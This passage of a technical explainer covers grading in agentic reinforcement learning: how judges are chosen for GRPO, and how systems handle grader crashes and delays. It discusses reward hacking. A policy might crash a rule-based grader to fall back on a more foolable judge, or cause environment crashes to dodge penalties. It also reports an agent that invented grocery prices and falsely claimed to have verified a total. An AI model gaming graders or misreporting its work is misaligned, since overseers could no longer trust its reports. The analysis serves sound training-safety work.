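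Huawei reduces waiting in three ways. It grades each rollout as soon as the rollout finishes instead of waiting for the whole batch, and it starts some checks while the agent is still working. It also distributes requests among several copies of the judge according to how busy they are and what text they have recently processed. If two requests begin with the same long task description, the same copy can handle both without processing that description twice.

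### Choosing a reward model for GRPO

Huawei also has a method for choosing the judge, based on what GRPO will do with its scores. It compares each candidate with reference verdicts and computes five measures from 0 to 1:

- accuracy on the criteria, averaged so that a weakness on difficult criteria counts heavily
- how well the rewards rank the rollouts within a group
- how often the advantages have the correct sign
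- how close the advantages are to the correct size
- how consistent the scores are when the judge grades the same rollout repeatedly

The first measure keeps easy criteria from hiding failures on hard ones. If a judge is right on 95% of the basic criteria and 50% of the advanced ones, and nine criteria in ten are basic, its overall accuracy is about 90%. The equally weighted harmonic mean of the two rates is 66%.

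The next three measures can distinguish the two judges from the earlier example with four rollouts. Judge X wrongly marked one criterion as met in every rollout, while Judge Y made just two mistakes but in different directions. If both criteria count as basic, Huawei's formulas give:

| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the criteria | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ranking within the group | 1 | 0.50 |
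| Sign of the advantages | 1 | 0.50 |
| Size of the advantages | 1 | 0 |

Huawei takes a weighted sum of the measures and rejects any candidate that falls below a minimum on one of them. Judge X would have the highest sum but could fail the minimum for accuracy. Rejecting it might be sensible despite its perfect advantages, because the policy can never learn to meet a criterion from a judge that always marks it as met.

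A good judge or test suite can still give the wrong reward if it runs under the wrong conditions. Amazon checked 500 correct patches from SWE-bench Verified and found that the verdict on 15 of them depended on the conditions. Eleven of those verdicts changed when Amazon blocked network access. Before training, it therefore checks that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails; the empty patch passed on two tasks.

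### When a grader fails or is slow

If the trainer can't distinguish a broken grader from a wrong answer, the policy pays for the error. When the server that tests one of eight correct rollouts crashes, for example, a reward of 0 has the same effect as any wrong rejection and strongly discourages a correct answer. If the trainer discards that rollout instead, the other seven tie and the group has no effect. The systems handle failures and delays differently:

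| System | What happens after a failure | What happens during a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | If the group grader's output is unusable, the test results alone set the advantages. The trainer can exclude failures of the infrastructure from the update | Group grading runs in the background while other rollouts continue |
| DeepSeek | If the agent crashes its own environment, the attempt counts as failed. If another job takes the GPUs, the rollout resumes later | Training goes ahead once enough rollouts are complete |
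| AgentOmnia | A judge replaces a crashed rule. The trainer discards rollouts affected by a grading timeout or a failed outside service | Grading begins before the batch, and sometimes the rollout, is finished |
| Sandman | The trainer retries, then samples again if there is still no verdict. Failed tests earn 0 | The rollout keeps its place in the queue, and the learner may have to wait |

Xiaomi's fallback does little harm when it affects only the ranking of working patches. But the group grader also detects copied solutions, so a copied patch that passes the tests would keep its reward whenever the grader's output is unusable. The fallback also wasn't enough for a complete outage, and Xiaomi had to restart Pro's run when the network connection to the grader failed after step 14.

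AgentOmnia's fallback carries a different risk. A policy might learn to write answers that crash the rule, which leaves the grading to a language model that is easier to fool. If every other attempt in a group fails, GRPO strongly reinforces a wrong answer that crashes the rule and then gets past the judge. Huawei audits suspiciously successful rollouts, and in one it found that the agent had invented grocery prices and claimed to have verified the total.

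Discarding failed rollouts is harmless only if failures affect all kinds of rollout equally. Timeouts mostly affect long rollouts, so discarding the ones that time out favours short answers, just as restarting them does. If the trainer discarded every rollout that crashed its environment, an agent that was about to fail could avoid a negative advantage by causing a crash. DeepSeek's rule removes this incentive, but it also penalises agents for accidental crashes. One DeepSeek agent crashed the system by searching every file on the machine, which triggered a bug in the operating system.

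The effect of a slow grader on what the policy learns is less clear. In six pairs of runs, Amazon compared its original grading with a version that reused a limited pool of sandboxes. In that version, about half the gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds. After 150 steps, the policies trained with the limited pool solved 2.3 percentage points fewer held-out tasks. But Amazon had also removed three faulty training tasks and changed other parts of the grading, so the delay may not be the cause.
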